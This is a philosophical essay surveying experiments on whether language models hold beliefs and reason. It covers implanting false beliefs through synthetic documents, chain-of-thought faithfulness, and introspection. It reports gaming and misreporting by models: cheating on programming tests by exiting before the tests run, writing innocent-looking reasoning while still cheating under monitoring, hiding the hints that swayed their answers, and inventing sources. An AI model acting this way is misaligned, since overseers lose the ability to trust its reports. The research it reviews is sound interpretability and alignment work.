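Training can still produce beliefs that don't appear in any single document. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) taught one model only the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones, and the model could then identify the city as Paris. Models can therefore do more than store sentences when they learn from text, though they do so unreliably.

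### How deeply a model holds an implanted claim

Slocum and colleagues tested whether a model treats an implanted falsehood like something it learned in the usual way. They implanted 24 falsehoods, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, ranging from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They then looked for three signs of belief: whether the model used the falsehood when reasoning about distantly related questions, whether it maintained the falsehood when challenged, and whether its internal representations of the falsehood resembled those of true statements.

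To test distant reasoning, the researchers asked questions that did not mention the claim. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. They asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how fast hot ovens wear out. Claims from prompts and synthetic documents affected such answers, but directly edited claims mostly did not. The budget is better evidence of reasoning than the oven code, because the training documents are more likely to have mentioned oven settings than repair costs.

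The researchers challenged the claims by telling the model that its training had included something false, asking it to criticise a text that contained the claim, or having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Models tended to drop claims introduced through prompts or direct edits, but mostly kept those introduced through documents, except for some of the most absurd ones. Making a model think for longer hardly weakened the claims from documents.

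The researchers used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a network's internal activity as it processes a statement to predict whether the statement is true. Probes trained on ordinary facts mostly classified claims from documents as true and the real facts those claims had replaced as false. But they did much the same with claims from prompts, which the models gave up under pressure. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a mixture of implanted and ordinary statements. These identified most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about events shortly before. The synthetic documents used more words of surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected that rather than disbelief.

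A belief that survives a challenge is firm, but a speaker who is answerable to reasons must give up a belief that someone has refuted. In the debates, the opposing model argued for the truth and pointed out real contradictions. A model that resisted every argument would get a perfect score for depth of belief but fail the philosophers' test. Some resistance may still be reasonable, because the model has learned from tens of thousands of documents that agree with one another, and it often cites details from them to defend its belief.

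A similar problem affects a later attempt to make models believe claims in the prompt more deeply. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on documents about thousands of falsehoods. Before each document, they put the relevant falsehood inside a special tag. They then put a new falsehood in the tag, such as that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They wanted the model to consider the altitude when planning a trip to Canada's capital, without mentioning the tag.

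On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time. Training on 100 falsehoods raised the rate to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also became much less prominent inside the trained model while it answered. But when a user said that reliable sources disagreed, it gave in more often than a model trained on documents about the one claim.

The original model often went along with the falsehood but said it came from the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger counted this as a failure, which makes sense because they wanted the model to treat the claim as its own knowledge. But naming the prompt is a correct answer to "How do you know?" On Brandom's account, a speaker may defend a claim by referring the questioner to whoever made it. The trained model held the belief more firmly but gave a worse account of its grounds, sometimes inventing authorities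 for the claim and dismissing the truth as out of date.

### Side effects and uneven spread

Acquiring a new belief shouldn't change unrelated ones, but training on synthetic documents often does change them. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, trained models on documents meant to give them hidden habits, such as promoting themselves. The documents mentioned invented companies and people as if they were real. After this training, Qwen3-14B's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter is real rose from 1% to 55%, although the documents were not about him. The model seems to have learned that unfamiliar or fictional names belong to real things, which is a poor inference from documents about a few companies.

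Nutter and colleagues reduced the damage by training the base model on the documents, recording how its weights changed, and adding the same changes to the finished chatbot. The chatbot then assigned a 25% probability to Harry Potter being real. In a separate experiment with five false claims, this method implanted the claims a little less strongly (a score of 82 against 93) but avoided 73% of the drift towards treating made-up things as real.

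A forum post, *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?*, measured the spread to consequences more directly. The author trained two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, on synthetic documents. A probe then estimated how likely each model took various statements to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the average changes for two of the claims:

| Implanted claim | Model size | The claim | Its likely consequences | Denials of those consequences |
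|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 3 billion | +0.53 | +0.27 | −0.06 |
| Wrong instructions for baking cakes | 8 billion | +0.38 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| The results of sums depend on where one is | 3 billion | +0.21 | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| The results of sums depend on where one is | 8 billion | +0.54 | +0.16 | −0.26 |

The larger model's estimate for the claim about cakes rose from 0.09 to 0.47, but its estimates for the consequences barely moved. The smaller model's estimates for the consequences changed more, but so did its estimates for unrelated statements, so it did not clearly reason better. There were 20 statements of each kind, so small differences mean little.

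The effect of such training also depends on its subject. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and needless medical diagnoses. The training changed the models' attitudes when they were asked directly about these subjects, but not their answers to more distant questions or their behaviour in related tasks.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether changing what a model believes affects what it learns later. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests, for example by writing code that stops before the tests run, can start behaving badly in other ways. If the trainers say in the prompt that cheating is acceptable in this setting, the bad behaviour usually doesn't spread. Jose and Stastny tried to teach Llama 3.3 70B beforehand that such cheating is acceptable, using about 56,000 documents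 that presented it as a useful way to find faults in tests.

The model seemed to believe the claim in the documents. It defended the idea in debate, applied it to related tasks and approved of its own cheating. But after it had learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had never seen the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. Other documents linked cheating to ethical positions that the model had not previously associated with it, and the model adopted those positions after learning to cheat. Jose and Stastny conclude that the method adds new associations more reliably than it overrides existing ones. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, likewise found that documents about a model's intended values affected what the model learned from later training.

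Learning to cheat made the model behave badly elsewhere, which should not have happened if it had really given up the old connection between cheating and bad character. This is some evidence that it still held the old belief despite the new one. The evidence is not conclusive, because the bad behavior may have come from acquiring a habit rather than from drawing a conclusion, just as a man may sincerely believe that gambling is harmless and still be changed for the worse by it.

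### Did the model have a reason?

Even if an implanted belief spread to all its consequences, changed nothing else and was classified as true by every probe, McDowell could still object that the model acquired it through a cause and not for a reason. Direct editing is much like a blow to the head that leaves a man convinced it is raining. A belief can be thoroughly integrated and still lack justification. Someone with the delusion that the neighbours are spies may work out what follows from it, act on it and defend it against every objection. The experiments test how well a belief fits with the others, so the delusion would do well on many of them.

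Training on documents is less clear-cut than direct editing, because documents can contain testimony and arguments. A person who read thousands of independent reports that the tower was in Rome would have a reason to believe it. But the training procedure adjusts the weights to predict the words, whether or not the arguments are good. Slocum and colleagues cite earlier studies suggesting that when training texts conflict, models tend to adopt the more frequent claim or the one from the more trustworthy-looking source. Preferring the more trustworthy-looking source is at least a beginning of sensitivity to reasons, but it is reasonable to prefer the more frequent claim only if the repetitions are independent. The synthetic documents all came from one description, so their repetitions were not independent.

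People also absorb most of their beliefs without argument. Few of us weighed the evidence that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. We heard it as children and can now defend it with maps, photographs or the word of people who have been there. Sellars likewise allowed that concept use can grow out of conditioning. On this reply, what matters is whether the holder can give reasons for the belief when questioned.

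I think the reply succeeds against the objection about origins. An implanted belief may begin as a mere effect and still become answerable to reasons. But it then has to meet the standard we apply to people, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Models can offer support for implanted claims, though some of it is invented. They can also fail to use what they know. Slocum and colleagues' model that had learned a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the law as false when asked to criticise a text stating it. The model had grounds for rejecting the law but did not apply them to its own calculations. A person who did this would be failing to meet McDowell's "standing obligation" to examine what they believe.

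Telling a model that its training contained a falsehood is a weaker test than it seems, because a person told that one of their beliefs about recent news was false might also have no way to find it by thinking harder. A better experiment would implant the claim about the tower, then give some copies of the model good evidence that the tower is in Paris, such as consistent maps and railway timetables, and give other copies a bad argument of the same length. If the model's belief responds to reasons, the model should give it up much more often after the good evidence. It should then also send the driver from Lyon north again, without anyone correcting the directions separately.

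## Experiments on what causes a model's answers

Two jurors vote to convict a man of burglary, and both cite his fingerprint on the safe. The fingerprint convinced the first juror, but the second dislikes people from the man's neighbourhood and would have convicted him whatever the police had found. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone actually holds it *basing*. The first juror's belief is based on the fingerprint and the second's on prejudice, even if the second juror sincerely thinks otherwise.

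We may not be able to tell the two jurors apart by listening to them, but two experiments could distinguish them. If the laboratory announced that the fingerprint was someone else's, the first juror would reconsider and the second would look for another justification. If the man turned out to come from a different part of town, only the second juror would waver. Researchers run both kinds of experiment on language models. They change either the reasons a model gives or something it doesn't mention, and see whether the answer changes.

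### Why the reason must do the work

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Someone who has promised to visit an aunt might visit her only because she is rich. Davidson argued that the reason we act on is the one that causes the action. The same seems true of belief. Two jurors might both know about a fingerprint, but it might cause only one of their verdicts.

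A reason must do more than cause a belief, however. Suppose hours of testimony about the fingerprint put a third juror in such a bad temper that the man begins to look guilty. The testimony caused the belief but was not the juror's reason for it. Davidson later acknowledged this problem, and philosophers still disagree about how to describe the right kind of cause. The problem is worse for machines, because being a cause inside a machine does not make something a reason *for* the machine. A line in a chain of thought might affect the answer only in the way the testimony affected the third juror.

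Changing the content of the reason helps here. If the testimony had cleared the man, a juror who followed it would have acquitted him, while the bad-tempered juror would have convicted him anyway. A good experiment therefore checks whether the model's new answer follows from the altered reason. A failure would be hard to explain away. McDowell would want more than a pass, because he also requires the thinker to be able to ask whether the reason is a good one.

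Some philosophers deny that a reason has to cause the belief it supports. Keith Lehrer imagined a lawyer who believes in a client's innocence because of a tarot reading. The lawyer then finds an argument for the same conclusion and recognizes that it is sound, but feeling against the client is so strong that only faith in the cards sustains the belief. Lehrer thought that the argument still gave the lawyer knowledge. Brandom's account allows a similar view, since a speaker who can defend a claim may be entitled to it whatever first produced it. But responsiveness to reasons also requires giving up a claim when someone refutes it, and that part of the test depends on what sustains the belief, since the lawyer would go on believing even if the argument were refuted.

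### Hints that the model does not mention

In an influential early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position on a new question, even when the answer there was wrong. Barez, Wu and colleagues report in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) that accuracy fell by as much as 36% and that the chains of thought never mentioned the pattern. The models wrote detailed arguments for whichever option they had picked.

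Later models, trained to reason at length before answering, sometimes mention such influences. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

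Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rate at which they acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model family and its training than on its size. By counting keywords, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who read only the answer would usually not learn about the hint. These figures are rough, since three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

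A model can be right to follow a hint, because a professor's opinion is evidence and under Bayes' rule should sometimes change the answer. A model that wrote "I can't work this out, but the professor says C" would be relying on testimony and reporting it correctly. A model fails when it answers C because of the professor and then gives an argument from chemistry that had no effect on its answer.

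Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a cause can be incomplete without being false. If models omit hints only for brevity, they should mention them in some of their attempts. To test this, they sampled many chains of thought for each question. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts nearly 90% of the time, while two other models did so less than 50% of the time. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or was a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference.

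The 90% result shows that the model can report the hint, but not that it usually does. A model that mentioned the hint in only one chain of thought out of ten would still mention it at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time, because 1 − 0.9¹⁶ is about 0.81.

Their more useful finding is that some chains that never mentioned the hint still carried part of its influence, because the hint changed the written steps and those steps changed the answer. Similarly, a prejudiced juror might dwell on the fingerprint because of the prejudice, and then be persuaded by the fingerprint itself. The fingerprint is then a real reason for the juror's verdict, but the juror would have given it less attention if the man had lived elsewhere.

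Developers can train models to mention hints more often. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers gave models arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time, so a model could score about 75% without doing any arithmetic. Four changes to the training all substantially increased how often the models mentioned the hint. Since a model might learn to mention hints merely out of habit, the researchers also altered the hint separately in the prompt and in the chain of thought to see which one influenced the answer.

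Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, planted the reason itself in the chain of thought. They asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then began the model's reasoning for it with a decision to leave him out, either for an extreme reason (hatred of humans) or for a plausible one (pseudoscientific groups had misused his name). Afterwards they asked why Einstein was missing. The table gives averages over 50 such lists:

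| Model | Planted reason | Lists that still had the expected item | Explanations that gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Extreme | 26% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Plausible | 44% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | Extreme | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen3-235B | Plausible | 7% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | Extreme | 8% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | Plausible | 14% | 14% |

The text planted in the models' chains of thought clearly affected their lists. But the models usually gave some other explanation, such as wanting a variety of scientific fields. Even if the hatred of humans in the planted text was never theirs, they could have accurately said that something in their chain of thought had led them to leave Einstein out, and they rarely did.

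### Altering the written reasoning

Another kind of experiment alters the reasoning that a model gives. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took problems that a model had solved correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. The model could follow the error to a wrong answer, point out the error and correct it, or reach the right answer as if the error were not there.

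When an error was introduced into its written steps, Gemma 2 9B followed it in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of error made little difference. On long arithmetic problems, changing a number misled the model 64.5% of the time, about 16 times as often as on the school problems. The model seems to rely on its written steps only when it needs them to get the answer.

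If a model follows the error, the step influenced its answer, but a good reasoner would have caught the error. Pointing it out is the best response by the test of answerability to reasons, because the model then treats its own earlier claim as open to challenge. It is unclear how often models did this. Jia and Mu used another language model to sort the replies. Among those that avoided the error, the share classed as silently ignoring it ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the sorting model's instructions.

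A model that silently reaches the right answer may only resemble the second juror, because it may have two adequate grounds for the answer and need only one.

A model can also settle on an answer long before its written reasoning reaches it. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B from their internal activity. On MMLU questions, the probes predicted the answer well almost from the start, when another model that read only the text could not yet predict it. On graduate-level science questions, the two kinds of prediction improved together in DeepSeek-R1, as expected if the model was still working out the answer. When a model wrote that it had changed its mind, the probe almost always found a large shift in the same response.

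A decision made early can still be made for a reason. Sherlock Holmes may see at a glance that a snake killed the victim and only then explain it to Watson. His explanation is honest if the clues he lists are the ones that led him to that conclusion. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes of a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a tool, such as a search engine, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the internal activity towards the opposite choice, which changed the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The chain of thought often justified the new decision, even though the researchers' intervention had caused it.

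When written reasoning improves a model's answer, its content may not be the cause. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after writing meaningless dots, which gave them more computation steps but nothing to reason from. To show that the content matters, an experimenter has to change what a step means and predict how the answer will change.

### Evidence from inside the model

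Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, did this with puzzles about invented names. Suppose a prompt states that Dax's friend is Wug, that Wug's tutor is Fep and that Toma's tutor is Blick. Asked for the tutor of Dax's friend, the model writes "Wug" as a step and then answers "Fep". The experiment goes as follows:

1. Run a second prompt in which Dax's friend is Toma, and record the internal activity at the point where the model writes "Toma".
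2. Return to the first prompt and put the recorded activity in place of the activity at the word "Wug". The text still reads "Wug".
3. Let the model finish. If it uses the meaning of the step, it should now answer "Blick".

Qwen3-4B gave exactly the predicted answer 77% of the time, compared with 11% when the researchers put the same activity at a random position. Changing the original fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time, so 77% is close to the most one could expect. Editing the visible word produced it 88% of the time, which suggests that experiments on the text alone exaggerate how much a model uses its steps. The rate for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B was 55%, and it fell from 68% on two-step puzzles to 30% on six-step puzzles.

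The answer changed to what followed from the new step, which is good evidence against the comparison with the bad-tempered juror. But the puzzles only required looking things up, and the same might not hold for arguments about law or medicine.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for steps that the model does not write down. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" at once. It could have memorised the connection between the two cities or gone through Texas. To find out, the researchers built a simplified copy of the network with parts that are easier to interpret, and traced which parts contributed to the answer. They found that Dallas activated a pattern for Texas, which combined with a pattern for "capital" to produce "Austin". When they replaced the Texas pattern in the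 real model with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was reasoning and remembering at the same time.

One experiment compared two calculations. Asked for the square root of 0.64, the model worked from the square root of 64, as its written reasoning suggested. The other problem required it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, but it had no way to calculate the cosine. When the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4, the model divided 4 by 5 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. Changing the user's figure changed the supposed cosine to match, whereas in the square root problem the model gave the right answer whatever the user suggested. The model's written reasoning looked much the same in both cases, although it based one answer on a calculation and the other on the user's figure.

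A model can misdescribe its method even when it gets the answer right. Barez and colleagues recount that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with other calculations. When asked how it had done so, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Lindsey and colleagues' method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those successes. They could not use it to explain why the model attended to the user's figure.

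In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) edited prompts to look for causes in a wider range of cases. For example, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, giving the wrong range for its random numbers. When the researchers replaced the names "max" and "min" with "a" and "b", it made the error in 1 of 30 attempts. The model had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic. The names gave it some reason for its answer, since such names usually describe what the code does, but a weaker reason than the code itself.

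The researchers then gave another model three tools that describe internal activity and asked it to predict which edits would matter. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. Methods that can confirm a suspected reason in a chosen case do not yet help much to find the reason for an arbitrary answer.

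### A word that the model did not choose

Users can write part of a language model's reply for it, so a model that is to answer for its claims needs some way to tell its own words from inserted ones. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether models can do this. He showed a model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. He then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 typically called the word an accident.

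Lindsey ran the test again after adding a pattern that represents bread to the model's internal activity before the reply. The model then often accepted the word as its own and invented an explanation of why bread had come to mind. Adding the pattern later, while the user was asking about the word, had no similar effect. The natural interpretation is that the model compares the word with some record of what it had been about to say. But the pattern may instead have made the original sentence seem to be about bread, so that the word no longer looked out of place. To check the model's reading of the text, Lindsey measured whether it could still copy out the sentence, but it could do so even if the pattern had given the sentence new associations.

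This result is slight evidence that the model meets one of Leighton's requirements for owning a claim, that a system identify its earlier reasoning as its own. The model disowned a word partly because of its internal activity, not only because of how the text read. But "bread" is not a claim and nothing follows from it, so the model had nothing to defend or take back. A closer test would insert a false premise into the model's earlier output, with and without the matching internal pattern, and check whether the model defended the premise more readily when it took the premise to be its own.

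The ability is also unreliable. When Lindsey asked Opus 4 and 4.1 whether they noticed an injected thought, they detected and named it only about 20% of the time, even in the best conditions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could notice that something was unusual without being able to identify it, and often guessed a common concrete word such as "apple". Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the ability largely to posttraining. They found no reports of thoughts that had not been injected, whereas a model that had merely learned to talk about its inner states would presumably make some.

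### The objection from next-word statistics

Some critics think that no experiment of this kind could reveal reasoning, because a language model only computes which word is likely to come next. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives the argument a mathematical form:

1. A language model assigns a probability κ(*y* | *x*) to each possible next token *y*, given a context *x* of limited length. Mathematicians call such a function a Markov kernel.
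2. Training adjusts κ to match the patterns of words in a body of text.
3. To reason is to think logically and systematically. A kernel that did so would treat logically equivalent contexts alike, and would make κ(*y* | *x*) close to 1 whenever *y* followed from *x* by a rule of logic.
4. Nothing in the design or the training guarantees this, and models often violate it.
5. What looks like reasoning is therefore a set of regularities that the model has picked up from its data.

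The first step is true but rules out very little, because a program that proves theorems strictly by the rules of logic and prints them one symbol at a time is also a Markov kernel. The function κ specifies what comes out for each input, but not how the system produces it. The model can't rely on a table of remembered frequencies, because 100,000 possible tokens and a context of 1,000 tokens give 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible contexts, and trillions of words of training text cover almost none of them. For the rest, the model has to calculate. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether its calculation goes through an intermediate conclusion such as Texas.

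The fourth step requires a guarantee of logical reasoning that people do not meet. Most people fail the card puzzle about a simple "if" rule, and they often answer a problem differently when it is phrased differently. If reasoning requires only a good approximation to logic, we have to test how good a model's approximation is, and Højer's two conditions would be a sensible way to do that. Højer might answer that people at least try to be logical while a model tries only to match its data, but that would again judge the model by its training objective, which is the redescription fallacy.

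Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that a language model produces suppositions but never checks them. A person who comes home to a wet lawn, by contrast, may suppose that it has rained and then find out whether anyone had run a sprinkler. The criticism is fair to a model that answers immediately and has only its text to go on, but less fair to one that reworks a calculation after a challenge, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 often did in Huang and Zhang's experiments. Even so, redoing a calculation is not the same as checking a supposition against the world.

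### People misreport their reasons too

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an onlooker would, by thinking of a plausible cause. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to do the same when it describes adding numbers by carrying the one.

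In a 2005 experiment on choice blindness, Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps, and some justified the choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. Claude Opus 4.1 did much the same when it explained why it had said "bread". Without the planted pattern, it usually denied having meant to say the word, but an unrelated word is easier to notice than a swap between similar faces.

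A language model's false account of its reasons does not show that it has none. The shoppers in these experiments also gave false accounts, and nobody infers that they lack the concept of a stocking or never act for reasons. But the comparison is not evidence that models have concepts or act for reasons. We credit the shoppers with reasons because of everything else they do, and we would need evidence from experiments such as the one with invented names to credit a model in the same way.

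The comparison is also imperfect. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any pair, and they could not see what had actually caused their choice. Hao and colleagues' models gave a different cause even though the real one was written in their own chain of thought. Someone who adds 36 and 59 on paper can usually describe the method accurately.

Barez and colleagues think we should hold models to a higher standard than people for three reasons. First, in important matters, we check what people say against documents and other evidence. Second, training can teach a model to hide its aims. When developers penalised suspicious chains of thought, models learned to write innocent-looking ones and kept cheating. Third, we are free to examine the inside of a model in ways that would be wrong with a person. These are good reasons not to rely on a model's explanation of itself, but they have little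 bearing on whether it has concepts, since people who lie about their reasons still have concepts.

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think that giving reasons evolved mainly to justify ourselves to other people and to persuade them. On their account, we are lazy about our own arguments and much more demanding about other people's. In a 2016 experiment, Trouche, Mercier and colleagues showed people their own earlier arguments, presented as someone else's. More than half of those who did not notice rejected the argument, and they did so more often when its conclusion was wrong.

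If Mercier and Sperber are right, we should judge responsiveness to reasons by how a speaker handles an opponent's argument, and an inaccurate chain of thought matters less. The models do not do much better on this test. Those that Nikeghbal and colleagues tested were, like people, lenient towards their own arguments. Kim and Khashabi's models often gave in to a user's argument that they could recognise as the worse one, so they were weakest at responding to opponents' arguments, which Mercier and Sperber think people do well.

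## Single cases observed closely

Reading one exchange closely can show what else changed in a reply when the speaker revised an answer, and what the speaker left unchanged. A count of revised answers misses both. A single case can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how common it is, and the chosen case may be unusual.

### A conversation about AI companions

Muhammad (2026), in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, scores one conversation by Brandom's rules. The essay appeared in *The Oracle*, York University's undergraduate philosophy journal. In November 2025, Muhammad asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet whether governments should ban "AI boyfriends and girlfriends", and asked for an answer of 150 to 200 words. Two further prompts then put pressure on the answer. The first told Claude to reconsider in more loaded language, and the second presented it with contrary evidence.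 The table follows each of Claude's four original claims through the conversation:

| Claim in the first answer | After the loaded language | After the contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Adults should be free to choose their relationships and technologies | Unchanged | Weaker if the evidence is right, because the choices may not be informed ones |
| AI companions can give lonely people "genuine comfort" | Unchanged | In conflict with the evidence, if it is right |
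| They carry risks, such as dependency and social withdrawal | Stronger, with three new claims about harm and exploitation | Worse if the evidence is right |
| Governments should regulate them, not ban them | Unchanged, but with a stronger case for regulation | A ban may be justified if the harm is serious, widespread and impossible to reduce |

The loaded terms were "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". Muhammad compares them with "Boche", an old slur for Germans that Brandom discusses. Anyone who uses the word is committed to inferring that Germans are cruel, so someone who rejects that inference must refuse to use the word. Claude did not refuse any of the three terms. It agreed that dependency can damage users' ability to form real relationships, that manipulative targeting exploits loneliness, and that companies may be treating vulnerability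 as a source of revenue. It then pointed out that we regulate social media, gaming and dating apps without banning them.

Muhammad objects that exploitation of this kind could justify a ban, and that Claude never explains why the comparison with social media still holds. The point about a ban relies on a strong reading of "exploitation". Many people think casinos exploit gamblers but would still license casinos. Calling a product exploitative may entitle a speaker to demand a ban without committing them to demanding one. Muhammad's other objection is better. If companies manipulate lonely people into using a product, those people choose it less freely, yet Claude did not revise its claim about free choice.

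In the last prompt, Muhammad stipulated that long-term studies show AI companions make users more withdrawn and worsen their mental health. Claude replied that this "would create significant tension with my earlier claims". It said prohibition would become "more defensible", and its opposition to a ban would weaken considerably if the data showed severe and widespread harm without offsetting benefits. It also asked whether the harm might fall mainly on vulnerable users, whether better design could reduce it, and whether a ban would create a black market. But it never said that its claim about comfort had been false. Muhammad concludes that Claude described what a rational speaker would revise but did not revise it.

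Claude's answer was not necessarily evasive. Suppose Tom had asked Ruth to imagine that the core came away with the berry. She should have answered that it would then be a blackberry, but she would have had no reason to take back "raspberry", because the actual berry had not changed. Similarly, if Muhammad was asking Claude to imagine a study, that gave Claude no reason to retract its claim about the real world. If he was reporting real studies, Claude had only a stranger's word for them, with no authors, titles or methods. That might justify some loss of confidence, but a model that immediately declared itself refuted would look sycophantic.

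Muhammad anticipates part of this reply and does not object to caution as such. The objection is that hedging let Claude describe what evidence would defeat its claim without accepting that evidence. But anyone who reasons from a supposition does this.

The two claims also may not conflict. Alcohol can comfort a person and harm them over time, and a product that makes most users worse off may still help some. Muhammad counts Claude's question about vulnerable users among its ways of avoiding a reversal, but the question is directly relevant to whether the claims conflict. Claude was evasive, though, when it said that the findings would "directly contradict" the benefits it had claimed but didn't say what governments should do if the findings were true. It could have given a definite answer without believing the studies.

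Muhammad also considers the objection that people hedge in the same way, and replies that people, unlike Claude, belong to a lasting practice in which others can hold them to what they said. If this difference settles the matter, the conversation was unnecessary, because Claude would have failed even if it had plainly retracted every claim.

The conversation shows that a model can identify which of its earlier claims a new finding threatens and which conclusion depended on that claim. It can't show whether Claude usually hedges like this, because a model chooses its words partly at random, and the same three prompts might have produced an outright retraction on another run. Muhammad also didn't hold a second conversation for comparison. One could paste a sound study into one conversation and an obviously faulty study into another. A cautious speaker would stop saying "if" after reading the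 sound study, while an evasive one would keep saying it.

### Wording that outruns its support

Claude also told Muhammad that the commodification of intimacy raises "troubling questions". Such wording sounds thoughtful but commits the speaker to very little. In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) measures how much of this wording models produce, along with other signs that a claim sounds better supported than it is. Bakhshi draws on Brandom to explain why this matters. When a claim sounds stronger than the speaker is entitled to make it, readers will use it as a premise in their own reasoning, and the speaker will probably never have to answer for the result.

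Bakhshi collected 225 argumentative essays, 75 in each of three groups. Experts wrote the first group for publications such as *Aeon* and *The New Yorker*, and non-experts wrote the second for sites such as *Medium*. The essays in both groups dated from before November 2022, to exclude essays that a chatbot might have helped to write. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the third group, on questions taken from the experts' essays.

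A language model then went through every essay and marked three sorts of wording. Rhetorical devices included rhetorical questions and lists of three parallel phrases. Genuine markers of uncertainty or evidence included "may" and "some studies suggest". Performed hesitancy meant remarks that sound uncertain without saying what is uncertain or why, such as a comment on how complex the issue is. Bakhshi combined the three into a score:

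*Divergence = devices per sentence × performed hesitancy per sentence ÷ (1 + genuine markers per sentence)*

| Average | Experts | Non-experts | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine markers per sentence | 0.283 | 0.182 | 0.242 |
| Performed hesitancy per sentence | 0.057 | 0.058 | 0.114 |
| Lists of three per essay | 3.7 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Rhetorical questions per essay | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| Essays that leave the question open | 2.7% | 8.0% | 24.0% |
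| Divergence | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.017 |

The models performed hesitancy twice as often as either group of people. They also spread rhetorical devices more evenly through an essay than human writers, who tended to bunch them together, perhaps where they served the argument. Bakhshi found no significant differences among the four models, but with only 12 to 31 essays from each, the comparison could easily have missed a modest one. The models' essays were also longer, so although they had nearly twice as many lists of three as the experts' essays, they had about 1.7 times as many per sentence.

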